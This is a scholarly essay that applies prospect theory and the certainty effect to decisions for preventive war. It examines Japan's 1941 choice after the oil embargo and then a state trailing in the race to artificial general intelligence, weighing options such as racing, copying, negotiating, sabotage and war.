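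This evidence concerns how people respond to the size of a disaster. Slovic and colleagues gave participants an expected death toll for each option and did not test how they would treat a small probability of nuclear war, so the results do not show whether leaders would overweight a 1 per cent chance. The victims were foreign civilians killed by the participants' own side. Leaders deciding whether to risk nuclear attacks on their own cities may feel the loss much more strongly. Around 70 per cent of all preferences were for continuing the ground war, and some of those who rejected the bomb worried that other countries would use theirs.

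Larger stakes may make people more cautious about likely losses. In experiments by Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre, participants faced an 80 per cent chance of losing up to 90 euros. They tended to avoid gambles at fair odds when the possible loss was large, but often accepted them when it was small. Prospect theory predicts that people will gamble in both cases. These losses were far smaller than a national defeat, but if caution keeps growing with the stakes, the worked case exaggerates the appeal of war even before the nuclear risk is included.

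### What anyone can know about the odds

According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy later put the odds that the Soviet Union would go to war over its missiles in Cuba in 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought the danger of nuclear war had been much smaller, but added that such a risk "can be very small indeed and still much too large for comfort".

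Kennedy's remark was about war of any kind, so the two remarks don't address quite the same thing. Even so, the two men sat through the same meetings and came away with very different impressions.

If Kennedy really believed the odds were one in three, his caution doesn't require the explanation sometimes given for it, that leaders give nuclear risks extra weight. On the 1992 parameters, a one-in-three chance has a weight of 0.35, almost the same as its actual probability. To show that a leader overweighted a small chance, a historian needs evidence from the time that the leader thought the chance was small. Bundy's remark can also be explained without overweighting, because a small chance of an enormous loss can still mean a large expected loss.

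The historical record can't settle what the true odds are. Suppose there have been 20 crises since 1945 that could have led to nuclear war, all with the same level of risk. This is how likely it is that all 20 would have ended without one:

| Chance of nuclear war in each crisis | Chance that all 20 end safely |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |

The absence of nuclear war in past crises would be unsurprising whether the chance of escalation were 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent, and is compatible even with 5 per cent. The break-even in the worked case is 0.2 per cent, so the record can't show whether the risk is above or below it. The record also comes from survivors, since a large nuclear war in one of those crises might have left nobody to compile the statistics.

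Experts can try to estimate the chance of nuclear escalation by breaking it into steps. They might put the chance that the rival retaliates against a strike at 40 per cent, the chance that the fighting then spreads at 25 per cent, and the chance that the wider war becomes nuclear at 10 per cent. Multiplied together, these come to 1 per cent. If each figure could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the answer could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 8 per cent. Each step also depends on choices that leaders on both sides have not yet made, and on accidents that nobody has thought of.

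Harrington and Downer doubt that cognitive psychology can do as much for nuclear strategy as it has for economics. There is good reason to share some of that doubt, because the probability of nuclear escalation is unknown. Psychologists who report that people overweight a 1 per cent chance have usually set that chance themselves. With nuclear war, an outsider can't tell whether a leader is overweighting a small risk or has correctly judged the risk to be larger.

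An analyst can still ask how likely the leaders themselves think nuclear escalation is. If their estimate is unknown, it makes sense to repeat the calculation at several probabilities above and below the break-even probability, first with the formula's weight and then with a weight of zero. If the calculated choice changes between versions, prospect theory does not support a prediction about whether the leaders will fight.

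### Deterrence by shared risk

The economist Thomas Schelling based a theory of deterrence on the fact that nobody fully controls these odds. A government cannot easily convince an opponent that it would deliberately start a nuclear war over a limited dispute, because it would be destroying itself too. But it can raise the risk of an unintended war, for example by putting its forces on alert or moving troops towards a border. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Both sides face the danger, and the side less willing to bear it gives way.

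How well a threat of nuclear escalation deters a government depends on how its leaders weigh small probabilities. Suppose a government can give up something worth 100 points or stand firm, in which case it loses 2,000 points if nuclear war breaks out and nothing otherwise. To minimise its expected loss, it should give way once the risk of war exceeds 5 per cent. Leaders who fit Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters give way at about 2.5 per cent, so a rival can deter them with half the risk. Leaders who ignore small risks stand firm even at 5 per cent. The rival then has to raise the risk until they notice it, which also puts its own population in more danger.

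A threat that worked in one crisis may be too weak in the next, because each crisis that ends peacefully gives leaders another experience in which the disaster didn't happen. This extrapolates from the button-pressing experiments, and a leader who remembers how close the last crisis came to disaster may draw the opposite lesson.

A state can also become bolder if it expects its opponent to overweight a small chance of nuclear war. A declining state might strike because it believes its rival is too frightened of escalation to retaliate. This would be a serious mistake if the rival is one of those that ignore small risks.

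In *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence* (2002), the political scientist Jeffrey Berejikian drew on a different part of prospect theory, the finding that people who face losses are more willing to gamble. He argued that a threat is therefore less likely to deter a state that sees the status quo as a loss. A declining state is in that situation if its leaders still compare its position with the one it used to hold.

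In the worked case, leaders who have already come to terms with the decline count it as zero. To them, losing nothing in the war would be a gain of 100, and an ordinary defeat would be a further loss of 50. With the 1992 parameters, including loss aversion, the possible gain adds 18.3 to the value of war and the possible defeat subtracts 41.4, so these leaders stay at peace even if they ignore the nuclear risk. Leaders who count from the old position would choose war in the same circumstances unless they overweighted the risk of escalation.

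## How to test the explanation on declining powers, with Japan in 1941 as the case

To find the certainty effect in a real decision for war, a historian has to show that ordinary calculation would have kept the same leaders at peace. That takes evidence, from before the war began, that the leaders:

- called the loss from staying at peace certain,
- thought the war would probably fail,
- judged war's expected result, with its chance of success counted in, to be worse than decline, and
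- chose war anyway.

Historians can often document everything on this list except the comparison between war's expected result and decline. Without that comparison, the other evidence proves little, because leaders who think defeat would be only slightly worse than decline can reasonably choose war even when they are unlikely to win.

The choice of war does not by itself show that probability weighting explains it, because war can also be the better option by expected loss. In the worked case, the chance of success had to be above 33 per cent for war to be better by expected loss, and above about 17 per cent with the 1992 parameters. At 40 per cent, war is better by both calculations. Only a decision made when the estimated chance was between the two thresholds could distinguish the explanations, and cabinets rarely write down such estimates.

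The values leaders placed on the outcomes are just as hard to establish. In the worked case, a war with a 15 per cent chance of success has an expected loss of 127.5. That is worse than a decline counted as a loss of 100, but better than one that leaders privately count as a loss of 130. An analyst who infers how much leaders minded decline from their decision to fight can make any war look rational, just as one who picks the decision weights afterwards can make any war look biased. Leaders may also have overestimated their chance of success and reasoned correctly from that estimate.

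Even a case that met every condition on the list would not show that probability weighting was responsible, because the value curve flattens as losses grow, which also makes people gamble over losses. To separate the two explanations, a historian needs a moment when the decline became more or less certain while its size stayed the same. If probability weighting is responsible, a little doubt about a decline that had seemed certain should reduce the willingness to go to war much more than it would if only the value curve mattered.

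The beliefs also have to belong to the same people. If one minister thinks decline is certain and another thinks the war is hopeless, the cabinet as a whole may appear to meet the conditions even though nobody in it does.

### Preventive war in the laboratory

An experimenter can set the odds and payoffs that a historian has to guess. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) turned Fearon's commitment problem into a game for students in Nanjing. Each round had two stages. In each stage, a rising player offered a declining player a share of 10 tokens, and the declining player either accepted or fought. A war cost each side 5 tokens and gave the winner 20, the total at stake across the two stages. The declining player's chance of winning fell from 80 per cent in the first stage to 30 per cent in the second.

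Fighting in the first stage was worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average to the declining player. The rising player could hand over at most 10 tokens in that stage and had no reason to give anything in the second, when a war was worth only 1 token to the declining player. A declining player who cared only about average earnings should therefore always have fought in the first stage.

The other versions changed one feature each. This is how often the declining player started a war in the first stage:

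| Version | Prediction | Wars |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | War | 56.6% |
| First-stage chance of winning cut to 70% | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player's promise for the second stage is binding | Peace | 44.3% |
| Two minutes of chat before each round | War | 28.9% |
| Same opponent for all 20 rounds | War | 37.4% |
| War costs each side 9 tokens | Peace | 26.8% |
| War costs each side 1 token | War | 71.8% |

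Players responded to the incentives in the direction the theory predicts, but far less sharply than it predicts. Chat prevented more wars than a binding promise did, even though chat messages were not enforceable. This was partly because rising players often failed to use their power to commit. In 42 per cent of rounds, they promised less than the 11 tokens that should have been enough to prevent war.

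None of the versions varied how certain the decline was, but the baseline included a choice with the same odds and proportions as Kahneman and Tversky's choice between 3,000 for sure and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Each player began a round with 5 tokens, so a declining player who accepted an offer of 10 finished with at least 15. One who fought had an 80 per cent chance of winning and finishing with 20, and finished with nothing if he lost. Eighty per cent of people took the sure amount in 1979, but in Nanjing only 53 per cent of the declining players offered 10 tokens accepted them.

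Here certainty favoured peace, because peace was a sure gain. Certainty also had less effect than in the original problem. The students played 20 rounds for small sums, which probably encouraged them to think about averages. Some may also have wanted to punish a rising player or win outright. Abbink and colleagues suggest that those who accepted may have disliked risk or thought an even split of the 20 tokens was fair. We can't separate these motives using the game's results.

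A version that tested the certainty effect would have to make the declining player choose between losses, as in the 1979 loss problems. The player could start with 20 tokens and choose between peace, with a certain loss of 15, and war, with an 80 per cent chance of losing all 20. In a second version, the chance of loss would be a quarter as large for each option, or 25 per cent for peace and 20 per cent for war. Peace has the smaller expected loss in both versions, but prospect theory predicts war in the first and peace in the second. The instructions would need to give the overall odds, since players told that a dispute has a one-in-four chance of arising might ignore that stage, as in the pseudo-certainty effect.

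Nobody seems to have run this test. *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Dong and Huang 2026) announces a follow-up in which the declining player can use sanctions to slow the rival's rise, but its six versions vary economic integration and the availability of sanctions, not certainty. The economist Marie Claire Villeval and her co-authors ran a different rivalry game and found the most conflict when economic prospects were declining. They can explain that result with psychological costs and reciprocity, without distorted probabilities.

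### A deterrence game with a worsening status quo

Writers on international relations often reason that a state will take risks simply because it sees the status quo as a loss, or be careful simply because it sees it as a gain. Carlson and Dacey (2006) checked this reasoning with a formal model in *Sequential Analysis of Deterrence Games with a Declining Status Quo*.

Carlson and Dacey analyzed a game in which a state called Challenger decides whether to threaten a state called Defender, without knowing whether Defender would rather resist or give way. If Challenger makes no threat, it stays with a status quo that is getting worse. They worked out what Challenger would do under expected utility and under prospect theory, and found that the usual claims are false under some conditions. The prediction depends on how the status quo compares with the other possible outcomes, as well as on whether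 Challenger dislikes the status quo and how likely a loss is.

A numerical example shows how the label can mislead. Suppose Challenger counts a successful threat as a gain of 50 and a failed one as a loss of 100. The table gives the highest chance of failure at which it would still make the threat, first by expected value and then with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, including loss aversion. (The numbers are invented and do not come from Carlson and Dacey.)

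| Value of the status quo | Expected value: threaten up to | Prospect theory: threaten up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10% |
| −10 | 40% | 22% |
| −30 | 53% | 49% |
| −50 | 67% | 74% |

With a status quo of −10, prospect theory predicts that Challenger will be much more cautious than a calculating state, contrary to the usual claim that a state facing losses should be bold. A failed threat would be a far larger loss than the one Challenger already faces, and loss aversion exaggerates the difference. Prospect theory makes Challenger bolder than a calculating state only when the status quo is worse than about −36.

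The risk Challenger will run also rises faster under prospect theory. As the status quo falls from 0 to −10, that risk more than doubles, while by expected value it rises by only seven points. The value curve is steepest around the reference point, so a small first loss matters a great deal. In *The Sensitivity of Critical Risk Values to Small Changes* (2008), Carlson and Dacey report that Challenger's decision in games of this kind can be remarkably sensitive to the value of the status quo. Their earlier *Sequential Decision Analysis of the Traditional Deterrence Game* fixed that value at zero.

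A quotation of a minister lamenting his country's losses shows at most that the status quo had a negative value for him. To predict whether he would fight, a historian needs to know roughly how bad he thought the status quo was compared with a defeat.

### Japan's options after the embargo

In July 1941 Japan, already four years into a war in China, occupied southern Indochina, and the United States froze Japanese assets. President Roosevelt seems to have wanted a limited embargo that he could tighten later, but officials in the State and Treasury departments refused every licence, and trade stopped. Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, writes that this cut off 80 per cent of the oil Japan needed. Japan's oil stocks would last 18 to 24 months at normal consumption, and less if it fought a major campaign.

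To get the oil embargo lifted, Japan would have had to leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw from Indochina and China. Its leaders could wait while the fuel ran out, accept the American terms and lose much of their empire, or seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, which they expected would lead to war with the United States.

Japan's leaders spoke of running out of fuel as a fact, though their estimates of when differed by a year or more. On 6 September 1941 Teiichi Suzuki, who headed the planning board, told a conference before the Emperor that national power was "declining day by day" and that liquid fuel would run out by June or July 1942, even with strict controls on civilian use. In November the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, said it would run out in two years, and feared that Japan would then "become a third-class nation".

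Japan's naval position was also about to worsen. In late 1941 its navy had 70 per cent of the American navy's tonnage. Japanese planners expected the figure to fall to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. This forecast was unusually reliable because Congress had already passed the law funding the ships.

Few of Japan's leaders were confident about a war. At the end of July Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, recommended war to the Emperor. Saito (2014), in *リアリズムとリベラリズムの相克* (“The Conflict between Realism and Liberalism”), quotes an admiral's diary on what followed. The Emperor asked about a long war, and Nagano replied that he could not count on winning one, although victory was promised in the document he had brought. The Emperor apparently wondered why anyone would start a war with no prospect of success. Saito concludes that the leaders, to varying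 degrees, never managed to feel hopeful about a war with the United States.

Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet, wrote about two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, "We must not start a war with so little chance of success."

Japan's leaders did have an idea of how the war might end. According to a paper for the September conference, the war would be long and an American surrender was almost out of the question, but American opinion might change if Japan did remarkably well in South-East Asia or if Britain surrendered. They hoped for a settlement that let Japan keep what it had taken.

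A Waseda University thesis chapter, *太平洋戦争* ("The Pacific War"), compares the decision to jumping from the stage of Kiyomizu, a Japanese idiom for a desperate leap that refers to a temple platform over a hillside in Kyoto. Japan's leaders considered their decline decisive and saw no other way to stop it, so they put their hopes in a short war although they expected to lose a long one.

### Attempts to explain the decision with prospect theory

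That description resembles the 900-dollar problem, and several scholars have used prospect theory to explain the decision.

Levi and Whyte (1997), in *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions*, made the most systematic test. They coded transcripts of the Japanese leaders' deliberations from July to December 1941 for the reference point each speaker used and the riskiness of the policy he recommended. The two were related as prospect theory predicts. Levi and Whyte concluded that the leaders saw a choice between losses and seem to have gone to war to avoid losses they perceived as certain.

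The association between reference points and recommendations is evidence that the reference point mattered, and few other studies of foreign policy measure reference points. But the association doesn't establish whether the reference point or the recommendation came first. A general who already wants war has reason to describe peace as a loss, so the association would appear even if the reference point had no influence. Levi and Whyte tested for an effect of the reference point, which prospect theory ties mainly to the value curve. Their phrase "certain losses" describes how the leaders saw their options, but the association doesn't measure how much extra weight the leaders gave to certainty.

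Kobayashi (2025), in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, criticises the study on other grounds. Levi and Whyte treated representatives of the government, army and navy as a single decision-maker, although their interests differed. The transcripts begin when negotiations with Washington were already failing, which makes it hard to distinguish loss aversion from groupthink, the pressure to agree in an isolated group under stress. Levi and Whyte also did not show why giving way felt so terrible that leaders preferred a war others have called a strategic imbecility.

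Kobayashi answers by treating the army as the real decision-maker, because it blocked any settlement by refusing to leave China, and by tracing its feelings back several decades. The army had hoped that Manchuria would supply the resources for a future total war. When it didn't, the army pushed further into China instead of reconsidering. By the end of 1940 it had 49 divisions, up from 17 before the war in China, and military spending had grown from 11 to almost 40 per cent of the state budget in four years. In 1938 the general staff had planned to wind the war down gradually if it wasn't over by 1940, but commanders in the field refused. At the imperial conference of 5 November 1941, Tojo argued against withdrawal on the grounds that Japan had already sent a million men to China, suffered well over 100,000 dead and wounded, and spent tens of billions of yen.

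This account convincingly explains why the army found withdrawal unbearable. It is weaker as an argument for prospect theory, because Tojo's list mostly appeals to sunk costs, the money and lives that no decision could recover. People can persist because of sunk costs without giving certainty any extra weight.

The explanation may even undermine itself. Kobayashi reasons that a rational army would never have chosen war, because a defeat would have forced it out of China anyway and brought enormous destruction as well. Write *W* for the loss from withdrawal, *D* for the further damage from a defeat and *p* for the chance that war would avoid both. War then has the smaller expected loss whenever

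$$(1-p)(W+D) < W, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{D}{W+D}$$

If *W* is 100 and *D* is 50, the army needs a one-in-three chance, as in the worked case. If the army hated withdrawal so much that *W* was 450, a chance of just over 10 per cent would be enough. Stronger evidence from Kobayashi that withdrawal felt catastrophic would therefore reduce his need for a theory of bias to explain the war.

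Kobayashi describes probability weighting when he introduces the theory, and notes that people overrate the 10 per cent chance of losing nothing in the 900-dollar problem. But he never returns to probability weighting when he explains the army's decision. He attributes the decision to loss aversion, by which he means the whole shape of the value curve, including its flattening.

### The pull of a slim chance

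The account that comes closest to probability weighting starts with a group of economists. In September 1939, after the Soviet army had beaten Japan's at Nomonhan, Colonel Iwakuro Hideo ordered Akimaru Jiro, an officer in the army's accounts branch, to study economic warfare in case of a war with Britain and the United States. Makino's *陸軍秋丸機関による経済研究の結論* (“Conclusions of the Economic Research by the Army's Akimaru Unit”) describes how Akimaru recruited leading economists of several schools. The central figure was Arisawa Hiromi, whom Tokyo Imperial University had suspended after the police arrested him in a round-up of left-wing professors. The group was to find the weakest points of possible enemies and work out how long Japan's economy could hold out.

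The unit's report on British and American strength was long known as a phantom because historians believed no copy survived. One volume turned up among Arisawa's papers, as Makino relates in an article on the copies now at the University of Tokyo. The unit had examined the numbers, so a lack of analysis does not explain why the army went to war.

In his 2018 book on the unit, Makino Kuniaki suggested that gloomy figures may not have been an argument for peace. If peace meant certain exhaustion, war would very probably end in disaster but still offered a slim chance of something better, should Germany win in Europe and the Americans tire of fighting. Leaders who gave that chance extra weight would prefer war. An economist who proved to them that Japan could not hold out under the embargo would have unintentionally strengthened the case for fighting.

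Some arithmetic shows how much the slim chance could explain. Take a certain loss of 100 from giving way and a war that costs nothing if it succeeds. The table gives the worst defeat that leaders would risk:

| Chance of success | By expected loss | With the value curve only | With the curve and decision weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 105 | 106 | 120 |
| 10% | 111 | 113 | 133 |
| 20% | 125 | 129 | 158 |

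At a 10 per cent chance of winning, probability weighting makes leaders willing to risk a defeat up to a third worse than giving way, compared with a ninth worse without it. The value curve contributes almost nothing. But if the leaders thought defeat would be twice as bad as giving way, under these parameters they would have stayed at peace at any of the odds in the table. A bias towards slim chances can therefore explain Japan's war only if its leaders believed that losing would leave them not much worse off than a humiliating peace.

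Makino and the historian Inoue Toshikazu also ask whether Japan's divided command made its government more likely to choose risky options, according to Tsuneki (2019) in *特集「リスク選択とデモクラシー」に寄せて* (an introduction to a journal issue on risk and democracy). Saito (2015), in *日米開戦の政治経済分析序説* ("An Introduction to the Political Economy of the Outbreak of War"), also looks to organisational interests and the system of government for an explanation. If they are right, nobody may have weighed certain decline against war for the country as a whole. The army could treat withdrawal from China as its own certain loss and leave the navy to consider the odds of beating the Americans.

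### The case that the leaders were calculating

The rational explanation begins with the naval forecasts. If war was coming anyway, Japan had a better chance with 70 per cent of American tonnage than with 30 per cent. In the Pacific, it had ten aircraft carriers to the Americans' three. Record calls this the logic of preventive war, and considers the leaders' belief that time was against them "grimly realistic". Saito's figures also support this explanation, since the American military budget was only about twice Japan's when the war began, although the American economy was far larger.

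The political scientist Scott Sagan had made a similar case in 1988. On this view, Japan's leaders had an optimistic theory of victory in which Germany would defeat Britain and a discouraged United States would negotiate. Nobody in the autumn of 1941 could be sure that Germany would lose. In the worked case, if a cabinet put the chance of such a settlement at 40 per cent, war would have been a better choice than certain decline, even without any distortion of the odds.

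Record gives less weight to Japan's theory of victory than to the consequences of giving in. He thinks Japanese leaders confused hope with expectation, partly because they believed Americans were soft and divided. In his view, war was acceptable because Japan would have lost its independence and honour by giving in. The United States might have gone on to demand Manchuria, Korea and Formosa. He concludes that even a lost war was preferable to humiliation and starvation.

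Nagano put this view to a conference in September. He said Japan faced national ruin whether it fought or submitted, but it "would rather go down fighting than ignobly surrender without a struggle", because surrender would ruin the nation's spirit as well.

Honour changes the calculation. Suppose that withdrawal is a loss of 100, that defeat in war adds 50 in destruction, and that giving in without a fight adds 50 in disgrace. Peace and defeat then both mean a loss of 150, so any chance of success makes war the better option. Leaders who felt this way would have fought even without overweighting a slim chance of success.

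Given what happened to Japan, it is fair to criticise its leaders for valuing honour so highly. But that is a criticism of their values, not evidence that they gave probabilities the wrong weight.

### How well Japan meets the conditions

There is good evidence that Japan's leaders saw a certain loss. Suzuki and Tojo both described running out of fuel as a matter of time. But they were certain of something narrower than national decline. The oil would run out if the embargo continued, and the embargo would continue if Japan kept its armies in China. If Japan had accepted the American terms, it would certainly have lost territory, but its leaders could only guess whether the Americans would then have asked for more.

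There is also good evidence that Japan's leaders rated their odds as poor, at least in a long war. Yamamoto's warning is the most quoted, but he commanded the fleet and did not decide policy. Nagano's view matters more because he took part in the decision. He held both beliefs, since he expected peace to bring ruin and could promise nothing about a long war, and he recommended fighting.

The certainty effect would explain the decision only if Japan's leaders judged war's expected result to be worse than decline and chose war anyway. No one has produced a document in which the leaders who chose war made that judgement. Nagano's speech suggests the opposite, since he thought that Japan faced ruin either way and that surrender was the more shameful kind. Hara Yoshimichi, who presided over the Emperor's Privy Council, said on the eve of war that the country's existence was under threat and "there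 is nothing else we can do." These men believed that war was the less bad choice. They may have been badly wrong, but that error alone would not demonstrate the certainty effect.

The Japanese leaders' statements are also imperfect evidence of what they believed. Most of the famous quotations come from imperial conferences, where ministers presented a policy they had already settled elsewhere. A minister who wanted the Emperor's approval for a war had to call the decline certain, even if he privately doubted it.

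Japan in 1941 therefore fits the pattern of a state that gambles to escape a sure loss, and Levi and Whyte's coding gives some evidence that the leaders' reference point affected what they recommended. But the case does not distinguish probability weighting from loss aversion or a flattening value curve. The leaders may even have been making an ordinary calculation, while caring enormously about empire and honour and being too hopeful about Germany.

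The oil embargo looks like a natural test of the certainty effect because it made Japan's loss seem sure, but it also made that loss much larger and brought it closer. The historian Akira Iriye, whom Record quotes, writes that the embargo had a tremendous psychological effect because it replaced ambiguity with "a sense of clear-cut alternatives". Before it, Japan's leaders could hope that the United States would tolerate their expansion. Afterwards they moved towards war within months. The certainty effect predicts this, but a government that went by expected utility would have moved in the same direction in response to the larger and nearer loss.

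Levi and Whyte's transcripts might allow a better test. Researchers could code how certain each speaker called the loss, separately from how large he said it was, and track how his statements changed as hopes for the negotiations rose and fell. If a speaker argued for war when he called the decline inevitable but drew back when he called it only likely, and described the loss as equally large both times, that would be the first direct evidence from the case for decision weights. The coders would need to work without knowing what each speaker went on to recommend, and researchers should give most weight to the working meetings, where the leaders were still making up their minds.

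## What a state behind in AI is choosing between

By late 1941 Japan's leaders believed they had no bearable alternatives to war left, but a state that is behind in AI still has several. The usual example of such a state is China, which trails the United States in the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. If China's leaders became convinced that losing this race meant permanent weakness, they would face something like certain decline, but they could still respond without going to war.

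Researchers have written much about whether AI rivalry could lead to war, but very little about how leaders would weigh the probabilities. Applying decision weights to AI, as the calculations here do, therefore means inferring from experiments about money.

### Six options

The lagging state can accept its position and adapt, race harder, steal or copy the leader's work, negotiate limits, sabotage the leader's programme, or go to war. Suppose its leaders are certain they will lose 100 points if they accept the rival's lead. Here is each option as a prospect, with invented numbers. The felt losses are calculated with the 1992 parameters, first with the nuclear risk overweighted as the formula predicts and then with it ignored.

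| Option | Possible outcomes | Expected loss | Felt loss, nuclear risk overweighted | Felt loss, nuclear risk ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept and adapt | Lose 100 for sure | 100 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Race harder | 20%: catch up, lose 10; 80%: fail, lose 110 | 90 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Steal or copy | 50%: stay close behind, lose 50; 50%: fail, lose 105 | 77.5 | 44.3 | 44.3 |
| Negotiate | 40%: agreement, lose 40; 60%: no agreement, lose 100 | 76 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
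| Sabotage | 50%: delay the rival, lose 30; 49.5%: fail, lose 110; 0.5%: nuclear war, lose 2,000 | 79.5 | 57.8 | 39.3 |
| War | 30%: win, lose nothing; 65%: defeat, lose 150; 5%: nuclear war, lose 2,000 | 197.5 | 128.7 | 48.3 |

Leaders who ignore the nuclear risk and compare war only with acceptance will fight, because war has a smaller felt loss (48.3) than acceptance (57.5). If they consider all six options, they won't fight, because the other four all have smaller felt losses than war. An analyst who considers only decline and war can therefore predict a war that the same leaders, with the same distorted weights, would have no reason to start if they considered every option.

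Racing harder is a gamble too, although governments rarely describe it as one. In this example, the state gives up 10 points and will probably still lose. Racing may also make accidents more likely, which is not counted in the table. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage warns that fierce competition encourages companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security.

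Copying may be more attractive than it seems to US policymakers. Karl Mueller, of the American research organisation RAND, suggests in the same volume that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and follow quickly, expecting to make better use of the technology. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. A state with this plan has a good reason not to attack, since an attack would interrupt the research it hopes to copy.

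The options can also fail one after another. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. If so, the choice narrows to decline or war, the first and last rows of the table, only when nothing else seems to work. The decision then depends on whether anyone takes the nuclear risk seriously.

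### The claim that the first state to AGI wins for good

How much a lagging state stands to lose depends on what AGI would do for the winner. Mueller lists four advantages its advocates have suggested: military and cyber power that nobody can resist, defences that even a large nuclear attack could not penetrate, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating an adversary's politics.

Hendrycks and Khoja explain the reasoning behind the strongest version of this claim, which concerns superintelligence, or AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. A state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. It could gain this lead through what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation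 builds a better one. No promise it made to use such power peacefully would be believable.

The last step is Fearon's commitment problem in a new setting. Recursion is the more contentious one, and it explains why a lead of a few months might matter. If capability doubles every year, a state six months behind has about 70 per cent of the leader's capability. If automated research makes capability double every month, the same six months leave it with less than 2 per cent. (Nobody can measure capability this neatly, but the arithmetic shows why people who expect recursion aren't comforted by a small gap.)

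### Fearon's reply

In his chapter, James Fearon rejects the military half of the claim. To escape the nuclear stalemate, a state with AGI would have to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or build a nearly perfect defence against them. He thinks neither is likely.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If there were 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that they all worked would be only about 37 per cent. More intelligence would improve the planning, but hardware would still fail and the opponent would respond. It could add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks, or choose its moves at random, which no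 amount of intelligence can predict.

Missile defence seems even harder to Fearon, since an opponent can overwhelm a shield or find ways to deliver weapons around it. He allows an exception for something like reliable mind control, but doubts that policy can usefully prepare for that.

If Fearon is right, the usual measures of national power are less informative than they seem. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength decide the result. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake.

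A lagging state could still lose something. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state take or defend territory that isn't vital to a nuclear opponent, and he discusses how better targeting might help China in an attack on Taiwan. But he expects even these advantages to arrive slowly, because a brilliant weapon design still needs factories and trained soldiers.

Leaders persuaded by Fearon might put the loss from accepting a rival's lead at 40 instead of the table's 100. Acceptance then has a felt loss of 25.7, far below war's even when leaders ignore the nuclear risk. If a failed race now brings a total loss of 50, racing has an expected loss of 42, slightly worse than acceptance, but a smaller felt loss of 23.4. Under these parameters, a modest but certain loss would push leaders into a wasteful race but leave them far from choosing war.

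Fearon's argument is about what AGI could do, but whether leaders attack depends on what they think it could do. Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how fast it actually arrives. Brundage similarly argues that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Fearon's reply is therefore most useful as advice to leaders who would otherwise believe the stronger claim. An analyst can't use it to work out which of the two claims a particular leader believes.

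### How large the gap is and how sure anyone can be

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written when the gap looked stable, put China only about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025. At the end of 2026, the best openly released models are Chinese, and they are still some months behind the strongest American ones. The leading laboratories also have better models they have not released, so outsiders can't measure the full gap.

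Access to chips is the lagging state's clearest problem. Chinese laboratories had been using advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, so they did not need to import any. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times (November 2026) in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

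Chip controls probably lower the chance that racing harder will succeed, and they may make defeat look more certain. That resembles the American oil embargo on Japan, but Japan burned its oil and could count the months until it ran out. Chips keep working after the supply stops, and a state can design its own or get more from the ones it has. Its deadline is therefore much vaguer, which gives it more room to hope that it can avoid defeat.

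The earlier questions about whether decline is certain also apply to a state behind in AI. Wildeford and Delaney give reasons to doubt that the rival's lead will materialise or last. AI may improve without a sudden jump, and a state that can't build a leading model may be able to steal one. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries that lose the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later. Fearon's chapter is mainly relevant to whether the rival would exploit its lead, because a rival that can't disarm its opponent can't safely demand everything it wants.

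Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. He says most reports on official Chinese thinking agree that Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. They see the contest as gradual, and think spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. If those reports are accurate, the people most often described as the desperate losers of this race don't currently believe they face certain decline. Mazarr adds that this could change if a single, obvious threshold appeared.

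Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest period may be a long, ambiguous approach to AGI, when each state has to guess what the other can do and may guess wrong. Doubt about the loss weakens the certainty effect, but leaders can still misjudge how large the threat is.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

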